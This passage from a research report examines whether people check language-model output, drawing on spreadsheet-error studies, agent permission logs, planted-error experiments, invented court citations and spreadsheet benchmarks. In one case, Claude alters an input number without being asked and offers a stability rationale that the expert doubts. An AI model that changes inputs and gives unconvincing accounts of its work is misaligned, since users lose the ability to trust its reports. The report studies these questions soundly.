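The results below use *d* = 0.6, the average from the spreadsheet inspection experiments. The other numbers are invented to show how the rates interact.

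| | Error rate *e* | Checking rate *c* | Uncaught share *U* | Outputs | Outputs with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, careful use | 10% | 90% | 4.6% | 100 | 4.6 |
| Better model, little checking | 5% | 10% | 4.7% | 100 | 4.7 |
| Still better model, heavy use | 3% | 10% | 2.8% | 500 | 14.1 |

In the second row, the model makes half as many errors, but the user checks so much less that just as many go uncaught. In the third row, each output is less likely to contain an uncaught error than at the start, but the user produces five times as many outputs, so the total number of uncaught errors roughly triples.

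If a model's error rate falls far enough, less checking cannot cancel the improvement. With no checking, *U* equals *e*, so any error rate below 4.6% gives a lower *U* than in the first row. A model that was wrong 1% of the time would leave uncaught errors in at most 1% of outputs, and use would have to grow more than fourfold before the total number of such outputs was higher than at the start. The spreadsheet record has no similar case, because people's error rates have hardly changed in decades, while those of LLMs can change within months.

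The error rate also depends on what people ask for. *A model of errors in transformers* uses two numbers to predict how accuracy falls on long, repetitive tasks. One of them resembles Panko's base error rate for people. The predictions fitted three LLMs well on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions. Users who give a better model longer jobs may therefore see little change in *e*.

Long outputs are also harder to clear of errors. If an output has three errors and a reader has a 60% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all three is about 22%.

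Detection rates also vary widely by kind of error. Panko gives rough figures of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing mistakes, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas and about zero for faults in the overall model, such as omissions. Thorne and Collins suggest that AI may reduce small slips but repeat a wrong formula wherever someone reuses it. If so, the errors left for people to find will be harder to detect, and a rate of 0.6 will be too high.

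Advait Sarkar's group at Microsoft Research knows the spreadsheet record well but worries less about error rates. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe factual errors as "gaps we know how to plug". They see a greater risk in work with no single right answer, where people tend to accept anything without an obvious fault and stop using their own judgement. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit what its reader most needs. That summary counts as correct in the formula for *U* unless someone has decided in advance that the omission is an error. If Sarkar and colleagues are right, *U* could fall while decisions got worse.

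### What the spreadsheet record predicts

The predictions below are about LLM users in general, once LLMs are routine tools. The last column gives a result that would count against each prediction.

| Prediction | Basis in earlier evidence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking falls as successful uses accumulate | People watched a steadily reliable machine less closely | People check as much after months of good answers as at the start |
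| A glance at plausibility replaces examination | Nearly all managers relied on a glance, and few examined formulas without a reason | Most users open the sources or redo the calculations |
| Polish and length raise trust | People trusted a long, neat spreadsheet most | The same content earns equal trust when it is short and plain |
| Confidence exceeds accuracy, among experts too | Experienced builders were confident in files that had errors | Experts' stated chances of being right match their results |
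| General warnings help only a little | Gene-name errors continued after wide publicity | A standing notice leads people to find many more errors |
| Outsiders with access to the working material find the serious errors | Herndon found the missing countries in the original file | Users' own routine checks find most serious errors first |

The last prediction has the weakest support because it comes from famous examples, which are not a representative sample, and Public Health England found its missing cases itself. The material needed for checking may also be harder to get with an LLM. Herndon needed one spreadsheet, but someone checking an LLM's report would need the request, the source documents and any later corrections, and the user may not have kept them.

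### The rival prediction

Experience might instead teach people which parts of the output to check. A lawyer could learn that an LLM drafts letters well but sometimes invents court cases, and then check every citation and little else. The lawyer would check less but still catch the errors that mattered. This is the sensible allocation of attention that Moray and Inagaki had in mind. LLM users may be better placed to learn it than calculator users, who almost never see a fault.

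In the formula, *c* would then stand for the share of wrong outputs that people check, which can differ from the share of all outputs they check. If five of 100 outputs are wrong and a user checks ten at random, 4.7% of outputs end up with an uncaught error. If the ten include all five wrong ones, the figure is 2.0%. Choosing the right outputs to check can therefore remove more than half of the uncaught errors with no extra checking.

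Two arguments suggest that it is hard to learn where to aim checks. Panko warns against inspecting only the difficult parts of a spreadsheet, because short formulas far outnumber long ones and probably contain most of the errors. He also cites Allwood's study of people solving mathematical problems, in which checks made purely as a precaution often found errors that people had not suspected. And if Schneier and Sanders are right that LLM mistakes do not cluster around particular topics, there is less of a pattern to learn. But they were writing about the models of early 2025, and the lawyer's experience with citations would be an example of the kind of pattern they doubt exists.

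Both predictions imply that experienced users will check less, so a fall in checking cannot show which is correct. Researchers would need to give new and experienced users a mixture of right and wrong outputs and record which ones they check. The errors would have to be plausible, because users could spot absurd ones at a glance. If experienced users check less overall but still check most of the wrong outputs, the rival prediction is correct. If they check wrong outputs no more often than right ones, the spreadsheet pattern has carried over. Repeating the test after a change of model would show whether what users had learned still helped them when the errors appeared in different places.

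## How people check language-model output

Researchers and AI companies have run parts of that test. They have surveyed people about whether they check output, logged what users approve, and planted wrong answers to count how many people follow them. Very little of this evidence covers the same people for more than an hour or two, so it is hard to tell how months of routine use affects people's habits.

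### What people say they do

In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research asked 319 people to describe 936 tasks they had used generative AI for at work. The survey separated three kinds of confidence, as Akgun and Toker explain in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026). People confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking. People confident that they could do it themselves, or that they could judge the AI's output, reported more. General trust in AI made no significant difference. When people did think critically, their effort shifted from producing material to verifying it, fitting it together and overseeing the task, according to *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026).

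Confidence in their own ability seems to discourage spreadsheet builders from checking their spreadsheets, because the work is their own. When the work comes from an LLM, that confidence gives people a reason to question it.

The correlation between confidence and less checking doesn't show that anyone in the survey checked too little, because sensible checking would produce it too. A contractor who asks an LLM for a polite covering letter will be more confident in the output, and check it less, than one who asks for a price, and both may be right. The survey also relied on people's own reports of how hard they thought.

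Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These are percentages of employees, not outputs, so they don't show how much of the output was checked. The 56% also includes only employees who knew they had made such mistakes.

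Software developers are the best-studied group because Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. The share who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Trust fell in 2025. In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33% trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it. Developers with more than ten years' experience were the most wary. The most common complaint, from 66%, was about answers that were "almost right, but not quite".

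Within the 2025 survey, however, people who used AI more also trusted it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily use may build trust, or people who already trusted AI may have chosen to use it daily. Overall trust could still fall without anyone changing their mind if sceptical colleagues started using the tools later, perhaps because an employer wanted them to. A survey that questions different people each year can't separate these explanations.

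The next year's results look like a dramatic reversal. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announces that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31%. But the question had changed. In 2025 people rated their trust in the accuracy of the output, while in 2026 they chose among statements about when they trusted it:

| Statement chosen in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
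| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the total for the four statements that begin "I trust it". Someone who trusts only what they can verify could reasonably have ticked "somewhat distrust" a year earlier. Both surveys asked in similar terms whether people viewed AI tools favourably, and the share who did rose only from 60% to 62%. So the surveys are not good evidence of a large rise in trust.

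If the 48% act as they say, many developers are checking AI output. But in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 16% said they were visiting the site more often to check the source of an AI answer, a smaller share than the year before. This is a small sign that developers may be checking less, though they may instead be checking somewhere else.

Developers also describe themselves as careful with agents, which are programs that use an LLM to carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and editing files. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 people in April 2026. Use of agents at work had nearly doubled in a year, from 31% to 59%, but 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on its own. The share with strong concerns about accuracy had fallen from 57% to 47%. Respondents chose to answer and are not a random sample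 of developers, as Our World in Data points out about the annual survey.

### What users approve

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, by Anthropic's count, so for them it is a routine tool. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before taking an action such as running a command. Users could supervise it by reading each command or just click "yes".

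Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. To test how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

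This experiment measures *c* × *d* from the earlier arithmetic, the checking rate multiplied by the detection rate. The share of testers who read the command was 13.6% if every reader recognised the danger, or about 23% if readers recognised it 60% of the time, as with spreadsheet errors. In both cases, more than three quarters of the testers approved the command without reading it properly.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands that came late in a session, about 5% after 50 or more requests compared with about 17% early on. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that people check less as harmless outputs accumulate. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. Testers who clicked through requests quickly would have been more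 likely to reach their fiftieth. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these figures, since it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison pointed out that the check still let 11% through, but agreed that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't stay alert.

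Many users had already reduced the number of permission requests they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

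However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. This partly supports the rival prediction that people learn where to look, since a bad plan can waste an afternoon and a plan is easier to judge than a line of code. But users may reject a plan without finding an error in it, for example because they have decided on a different approach.

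Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

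It is plausible that people are aiming their checks better, but the figures don't establish it. Nobody measured whether the interruptions came when the agent was making a mistake. Someone who has stopped approving each step will interrupt more often even if they pay no more attention, because interrupting is the only way left to stop the agent. Anthropic notes that part of the change may just be people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

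The curve also pools everyone who signed up after 19 September 2025, so it mixes changes in individual users with differences in who keeps using the tool. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically from the first day and the other 80 never do. If 12 of the 20 and 18 of the 80 reach session 750, the share who approve everything automatically rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. That would require the trusting users to stay at nearly three times the rate of the others, so at least part of the rise probably comes from users changing their behaviour. To find out how much, Anthropic would have to redraw the curve using only people who reached session 750.

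Some evidence suggests that experience also helps. *America's next class war* (Axios, 2026) describes another Anthropic study, of more than a million conversations, in which experienced users got better results. They may have written better requests or chosen more suitable tasks, so they did not necessarily catch more errors.

Ordinary conversations give a hint about finished-looking work. For Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), researchers used software to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January. In 1,209 of them, the model, Claude, made something such as a document, an app or a piece of code. People in these conversations gave more instructions at the start but questioned the result less:

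| What the user did | Difference when Claude made a document, app or similar |
|---|---|
| Stated the goal clearly | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Kept refining the result | +9.7 |
| Asked the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

When Claude made documents and apps, people refined the results more but questioned the reasoning less. The fall in questioning is more surprising than its size suggests, because across the whole sample, people who kept refining the result were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning as those who didn't.

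Anthropic offers three explanations. People may take polished work to be finished, care less about facts when designing a web page, or test the result outside the conversation. The third is a serious problem for this measure, because the obvious way to check code is to run it. A fair test of polish's effect would show people the same content in plain and polished form.

### Experiments with wrong answers

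In an experiment, researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

In their first study, 359 people solved seven such puzzles. A third had no help, and the rest could consult a chatbot. The researchers had set it up to give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People with access consulted it for just over half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time, which is almost the same as the share of students who accepted the faulty calculator's answer for the grandmother's age.

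| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, having access to it lowered the success rate by 14.3 percentage points. People consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles, so if access alone did no harm, consulting it lowered the rate by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. Roughly one consultation in four therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one. Most of the other people who followed the chatbot would probably have failed anyway, since more than half of the unaided answers were wrong too.

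The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, and those without it at 65%. With the chatbot's right and wrong answers equally common, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 26 points. The gap was about 20 points for those without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

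Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined whether people become more careful with practice in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Over five conversations, they then discussed five of the questions with an LLM that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The LLM was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants, in half of them for others and in none for the rest. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants relied on the LLM after that.

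When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful LLM 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, an LLM's record made no reliable difference. One that had been wrong every time persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

The complacency experiments suggest that people watch a machine closely at first and relax as it proves reliable. In these conversations, however, reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. If that is typical, many people never start checking an LLM's answers, rather than stopping after months of good ones.

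Participants were not allowed to look anything up, so the study measures how well people judge an argument, not whether they would check it. The questions were also hard. A separate group of students got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing. A professional who knows the subject might do better.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. All the physicians had taken a course on using AI that covered the need to evaluate its output, and they could ignore the advice. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored about 85%.

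Longer answers also seem to raise confidence without good reason. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people LLM answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This matches the finding that people trusted long spreadsheets most. It is better evidence than the conversation logs because the researchers controlled the length.

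### Trials of remedies

Having the AI explain itself may not be enough to help people spot bad reasoning. Steyvers's result is one reason for doubt. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews another, earlier research on decision aids in which explanations alone did not stop people from relying on AI too much.

People judge a model's answers better when they are shown how unsure the model is. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to match the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, people's confidence came closer to the true accuracy. Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research had people choose between cars with the help of an LLM. Highlighting the figures that the model was less sure of in colour helped people notice the wrong ones and choose better.

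Like a spell-checker, highlighting misses some mistakes. A mistake the model makes with high confidence gets no mark, and may look safer than it would without highlighting. Neither experiment shows how people would treat the markings after a year of daily use.

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with other ways of forcing people to think, and found that participants relied less on wrong advice than people who got ordinary explanations. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, which is a problem for a company that wants customers to keep using its product. Jones and colleagues' results also suggest that the benefit is limited. All their participants gave an answer and a confidence rating before the conversation began, and an LLM that was always wrong still persuaded them about half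 the time.

Paying people for accuracy has done little on its own. Students hoping for a $5 gift card were no more suspicious of the faulty calculator overall. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice had this effect even when it was wrong and people were rewarded for accuracy. In their third study, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and gave them immediate feedback. People did better in general, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their scores.

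That seems to conflict with the large effect of feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiment, but people probably learned different things from the feedback in the two studies. After a few corrections, people can recognise an LLM that is always wrong and discount all its answers. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong at random, so people could learn from feedback to be wary but not which answers to doubt. Real LLMs fall somewhere between the two. If their errors follow a pattern, as with a lawyer's citations, feedback should help people decide what to check.

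### Invented citations

Invented citations should be easy to catch, because lawyers know that LLMs produce them and looking one up takes a minute or two. The first widely reported failure came in 2023, when lawyers suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the judge. One of the lawyers who filed the brief had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and got the reply that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

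The story made news around the world, but people kept filing court documents that contained material invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Opposing lawyers and judges found most of these errors when they looked up a cited case and could not find it.

Opposing lawyers don't always check quotations either. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were invented. The lawyer had drafted the brief, used ChatGPT to improve the writing and checked the result for errors with other AI programs, but had not reread it before filing it. The court discovered the false quotations itself and refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed or reported them.

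Some courts have decided that fines are too weak. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, and ordered them to show the decision to their clients and to opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. Judges have made the same mistake. Two federal judges withdrew rulings that summer after lawyers pointed out errors, and later explained that staff had used AI to draft them.

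The growth of the database doesn't prove that warnings and sanctions have failed. Far more lawyers were using LLMs in 2025 than in 2023, so the number of cases could rise even if each lawyer had become more careful. A fair comparison would need the number of filings written with an LLM, which nobody knows.

Invented citations in scientific papers can be roughly counted because someone can search a complete set of papers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, searched the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It confirmed about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 papers, or 1% of the papers searched. The people who wrote these papers knew far more than most people about how LLMs fail, and several reviewers had read each paper. The 1% includes only papers with false citations that the software caught, and GPTZero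 benefits from publicity about them. The rate is far below the 31% of genomics papers with converted gene names, possibly because a false citation requires someone to have used an LLM for the references.

The best-known business case is a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the country's employment department. The department paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare benefits, and published it in 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book that Rudge knew didn't exist. Further checks found other invented works and a false quotation from a court judgment.

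In October, Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used an LLM and listed 127 references instead of 141. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. If that is true, it suggests that the missing sources had done little to support them.

The people who found these errors each had a reason to look or special knowledge, as Herndon did with Reinhart and Rogoff's averages. Unlike him, they did not need the working file. Anyone can look up a citation, so a false one is unusually easy for an outsider to find. Checking an LLM's summary of a real case takes much longer, and an omission may leave nothing to look up. Invented citations are therefore probably a small and unrepresentative part of the errors that get through.

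### How the predictions have done

None of the evidence flatly contradicts any of the six predictions, but most of them have had only a partial test:

| Prediction | Result so far | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking falls as successful uses accumulate | Supported within a working session, untested over months | Logs mix changes in each user with differences in who stays |
| A glance replaces examination | Supported for permission requests, uncertain elsewhere | Many developers say they verify output, but surveys can't show how well |
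| Polish and length raise trust | Supported for length, untested for polish | Documents and apps differ from chat in more than appearance |
| Confidence exceeds accuracy, among experts too | Supported for the general public, untested for experts | Doctors followed wrong advice, but that doesn't show how sure they were |
| General warnings help only a little | Untested | Court cases kept growing after wide publicity, but so did use |
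| Outsiders with access to the working material find the serious errors | Untested | Errors that users catch themselves seldom become public |

The rival prediction, that experienced users check less but are better at choosing what to check, also remains unresolved. People do have some of this ability. In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants overrode 20.2% of the wrong answers they received and 7.3% of the right ones. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while ordinary users reject about 3% of all commands. These are different groups, but the difference suggests that people pay some extra attention to dangerous commands.

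Within a session, the testers appeared to get worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. After 50 or more requests they barely distinguished the two, refusing about 5% of dangerous commands, compared with the 3% of all commands that users reject in everyday work. The testers received no feedback, though, and a developer whose agent has once deleted the wrong folder may behave quite differently.

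## Spreadsheets written by language models and tools for checking them

When an LLM builds a spreadsheet, the user has to check both the model's formulas and their own request. Software can help a great deal with the formulas, but much less with a bad request or anything the user and the model both misunderstood.

### How accurate the spreadsheets are

In 2025, Grossman and colleagues screened five spreadsheet assistants with 16 short requests and chose the best, Excel AI, for further tests. Given eight more requests, Excel AI produced seven accurate, reusable models. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was nearly two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026.

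Results on the Wall task were less consistent. The assistant got both bids right but entered them as numbers, although the request had asked for formulas. The researchers then chose an option to make the file "dynamic" and got a model they would have praised if a student had built it. When they repeated the task with a shorter request, the bids were right again, but Excel had to repair the dynamic version before it would open, and some formulas were wrong or missing.

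Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, ran a set of tests called FLARE. One gave 20 models a version of the Wall task with Welsh granite instead of lava rock, and 16 got both bids right. In another FLARE test, only three of 17 models wrote a working formula to sort and reformat a list of names.

Newer models do much better. In spring 2026, Grossman and Hsu tested Anthropic's Excel add-in on five problems, ranging from the Wall task to a 1,420-word business case with 101 numbers (*Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, 2026). Claude modeled the business case in minutes, while Grossman had once needed half a day. The researchers compared Claude's results with those from their existing spreadsheets, which they were sure were right, using first the original inputs and then changed ones. They judged all five of Claude's models correct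 and wrote that the earlier finding "has been overtaken". The weakest version of Claude sometimes made glaring errors, but Anthropic removed it from the add-in during the study.

The one flaw was in the long case, where Claude had changed an input number. This altered the final result in the sixth significant digit, or by tens of dollars in a total of about a million. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that the change made the calculation more stable. Grossman, an expert in this kind of calculation, did not believe this explanation but thought a beginner might have.

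Five successes are also weak evidence of reliability. A tool that failed 45% of the time would still succeed five times in a row in about one of every 20 sets of five attempts.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), which came out in October, is a much harder test. Finance experts wrote its 101 tasks, which involve building a complete financial model from scratch. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The researchers tested more than 20 agents, each a language model combined with the product that runs it. To pass, a workbook had to have every answer right and meet nearly all of a long list of professional standards, such as stating units and keeping numbers out of formulas. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's programming tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

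The low pass rate partly reflects those standards. When only the numbers are graded, the most accurate agent got every answer right in 59% of the tasks of medium or greater difficulty, and in 45% of the hardest. There is no human score for comparison. Someone who gets 1% of formulas wrong has only a 37% chance of writing 100 unique formulas without an error, so 59% may not be worse than a professional's first draft.

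Poeltl and colleagues attributed 44% of the wrong workbooks to misread instructions. One agent, for example, paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Another 28% came from poor professional judgement, such as comparing a profit that included other income with a budget that excluded it. Among the Claude and GPT agents, these two causes accounted for 85% of the wrong workbooks, and mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet model accounted for 13%. The weaker agents' failures were split almost evenly between these two groups of causes.

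So the better models have largely stopped making the mistakes that someone reading the formulas carefully would catch. If the 13% applied to the most accurate agent, a tool that found every building mistake would cut its failures on the harder tasks from 41 in 100 to about 36.

The workbooks can also be hard to read. According to *MBABench* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, Claude often packed a calculation into one very long formula, which can hide a mistake that separate steps would expose. Grossman and Hsu saw something similar when they asked Claude how the results would change with different inputs. The add-in could not use Excel's feature for this, so Claude put the whole model into a single cell and copied it down the sheet. The results were right, but they will be wrong if someone later changes the model's logic, because the copies won't update.

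In August 2025 Microsoft introduced an Excel function that sends a request to an LLM from inside a cell. Its help page advised people to use ordinary formulas for any task that required accuracy or reproducibility. That advice still makes sense, because Excel recalculates an ordinary formula in the same way every time. In September 2025 the company reported that Excel's new Agent Mode had solved 57.2% of SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 questions from Excel forums, compared with 71.3% for people. Those figures are now too old to describe the current product.

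### Language models as auditors

FLARE also included the tests mentioned earlier, in which Thorne asked LLMs to find errors in a simple profit and loss statement and got "very variable" results. The statement had 12 planted errors. The best of the 20 models found all 12 and the worst found two. On average they found eight, or 67%, the same share that people found in Howe and Simkin's experiment. The models did much worse on a second file with four planted errors, in formulas that classify triangles. None noticed that two of the formulas returned the wrong side.

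*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) used more realistic files, with 21 worksheets on average. Experts planted errors in 100 of them, and the models had to find and repair the errors without being told what or where they were. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully repaired 12 files, with one wrong cell anywhere counting as a failure. It corrected about half of the cells that needed changing. In files with errors in relative and absolute references, the category that includes the missing dollar signs in the wall spreadsheet, it corrected 57% of them. The researchers also tested four commercial products on a hard subset of 30 tasks, not all of which involved finding errors. The best, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4%.

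Since the experts planted those errors, the results may flatter the models. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) compared planted errors with natural ones, though not in spreadsheets. It studied written rules for coding agents in one software project, where 47 statements had gone out of date. Three Claude models each audited the files three times. Poeltl and colleagues made a similar comparison for the LLM that judged their workbooks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

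| Model | Material | Planted errors found | Natural errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rules for coding agents | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Rules for coding agents | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rules for coding agents | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial spreadsheets | 97% | 89% |

All four models found a larger share of the planted errors. The spreadsheet judge's rates are high partly because it had a list of specific faults to look for, many of them about layout, while the other models had to find anything that was out of date. The 89% figure comes from only 12 workbooks and counts only faults that human experts had found, so it leaves out any that both the experts and the judge missed.

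The advantage of a list suggests that asking an LLM a specific question, such as whether labour depends on the number of workers, should work better than asking whether the spreadsheet has any errors. But the user has to think of the question, and someone who forgot the second worker may not think of it.

LLMs raise few false alarms compared with the older auditing software, whose warnings were wrong 90% of the time in the Tuck group's audit. The nine audits of the coding rules produced only eight false alarms in total. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models rarely marked a correct statement as wrong, but concluded that they did not find and correct errors well enough for real audits.

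A more worrying failure is a false assurance that something is correct. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers took a table of facts from ten documents, swapped two columns, moved some entries to the wrong documents, and asked an LLM to check the result. The LLM missed all 40 affected cells and gave page numbers as evidence that they were right. A person who saw those page numbers would have less reason to check the cells than if there had been no LLM check.

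### Tests, plans and summaries

In test-driven development, the user writes a table of inputs and expected results, gives it to the LLM and asks for a formula that produces those results. The user then runs the formula on every row and sends any failures back to the LLM.

Thorne and Sarkar illustrate this with compound interest. In one test, £1,000 at 5% for two years should become £1,102.50. In another, a starting sum of zero should produce the message "Invalid input". They gave four such tests to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, and it wrote a formula that rejects negative numbers but not zero. As printed, the formula fails the zero test because it returns 0 instead of the message. Anyone who ran the tests would notice the failure, and would then have to decide whether the formula or the test was wrong, since an empty account is not obviously an error.

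Thorne and Sarkar cite a 2024 study in which LLMs solved more programming problems when the request included tests. The method works best for a single formula, because a whole business model seldom has a known right answer to test against. A user can still test parts of a business model. For example, a contractor who can't predict the price of a large building can work out what two workers should cost for a day.

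Gordon and colleagues use the term "co-audit" for tools that help a person inspect an LLM's output. ColDeco, one of the Microsoft prototypes, helps users inspect columns that an LLM has calculated. It splits a long formula into intermediate columns and groups the rows in which the formula behaves alike, so the user can look at one example from each group. In the wall example, such a tool would show wages of $240 before benefits if the crew size were missing. Someone who sees $240 for three days' work might remember that two people have to be paid. The tool does not have this information, so it helps only a user who looks at the steps and knows what they should contain.

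The better models mostly fail by misunderstanding the task, so checking their understanding before they build anything may be more useful. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a version of Excel's AI assistant that asks clarifying questions and then shows a short plan, which the user can edit before the assistant changes the workbook. The assistant could catch the one mistake that no later check of the formulas can find if it asked how many people would build the wall. The 24 people who tried both versions preferred the one with the plan and made fewer corrections afterwards, but the researchers found no notable difference in the finished workbooks.

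Another approach is to give the LLM a better description of the file. If a program simply pastes in thousands of cells, an LLM can lose track of which row or column a number belongs to. Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, describes a program that summarises the sheet first. It works in five steps:

1. It reads every value and formula.
2. It labels each value as text, a date, a number or an amount of money.
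3. It rewrites each formula in terms of relative positions. In a sales table, for example, `=C2*D2` in E2 becomes "multiply the cell two to the left by the cell one to the left".
4. It groups neighbouring cells that have the same type and the same rewritten formula. The 909 formulas in the total column of the sales table become one entry.
5. It sends the LLM this summary with the user's question, and the LLM either answers or names the ranges it needs to see in full.

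Cheng, whose company sells the software, tried this on 50 tasks with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. In the 27 tasks where the LLM still needed to read cells, it requested 77% fewer than with the plain method. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Cheng ran every task three times with each method and picked out the 22 in which the plain method had failed at least once. With the summary, the LLM got 16 of those right all three times. But if both methods sometimes fail by chance, the summary would look better on tasks chosen because the plain method had failed, even if it were no better overall. A fair comparison would also include the other 28 tasks, where the summary might have made the results worse.

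A summary like this can also make an error look normal. If the dollar signs are missing from the wall spreadsheet, the cost of brick is `=B13*B10` and the cost of lava rock is `=C13*C10`. The two formulas are identical in relative terms, so they look correct. To find the error, a program has to check whether C10 is empty. An ordinary rule can do this, and the older auditing software already has one.

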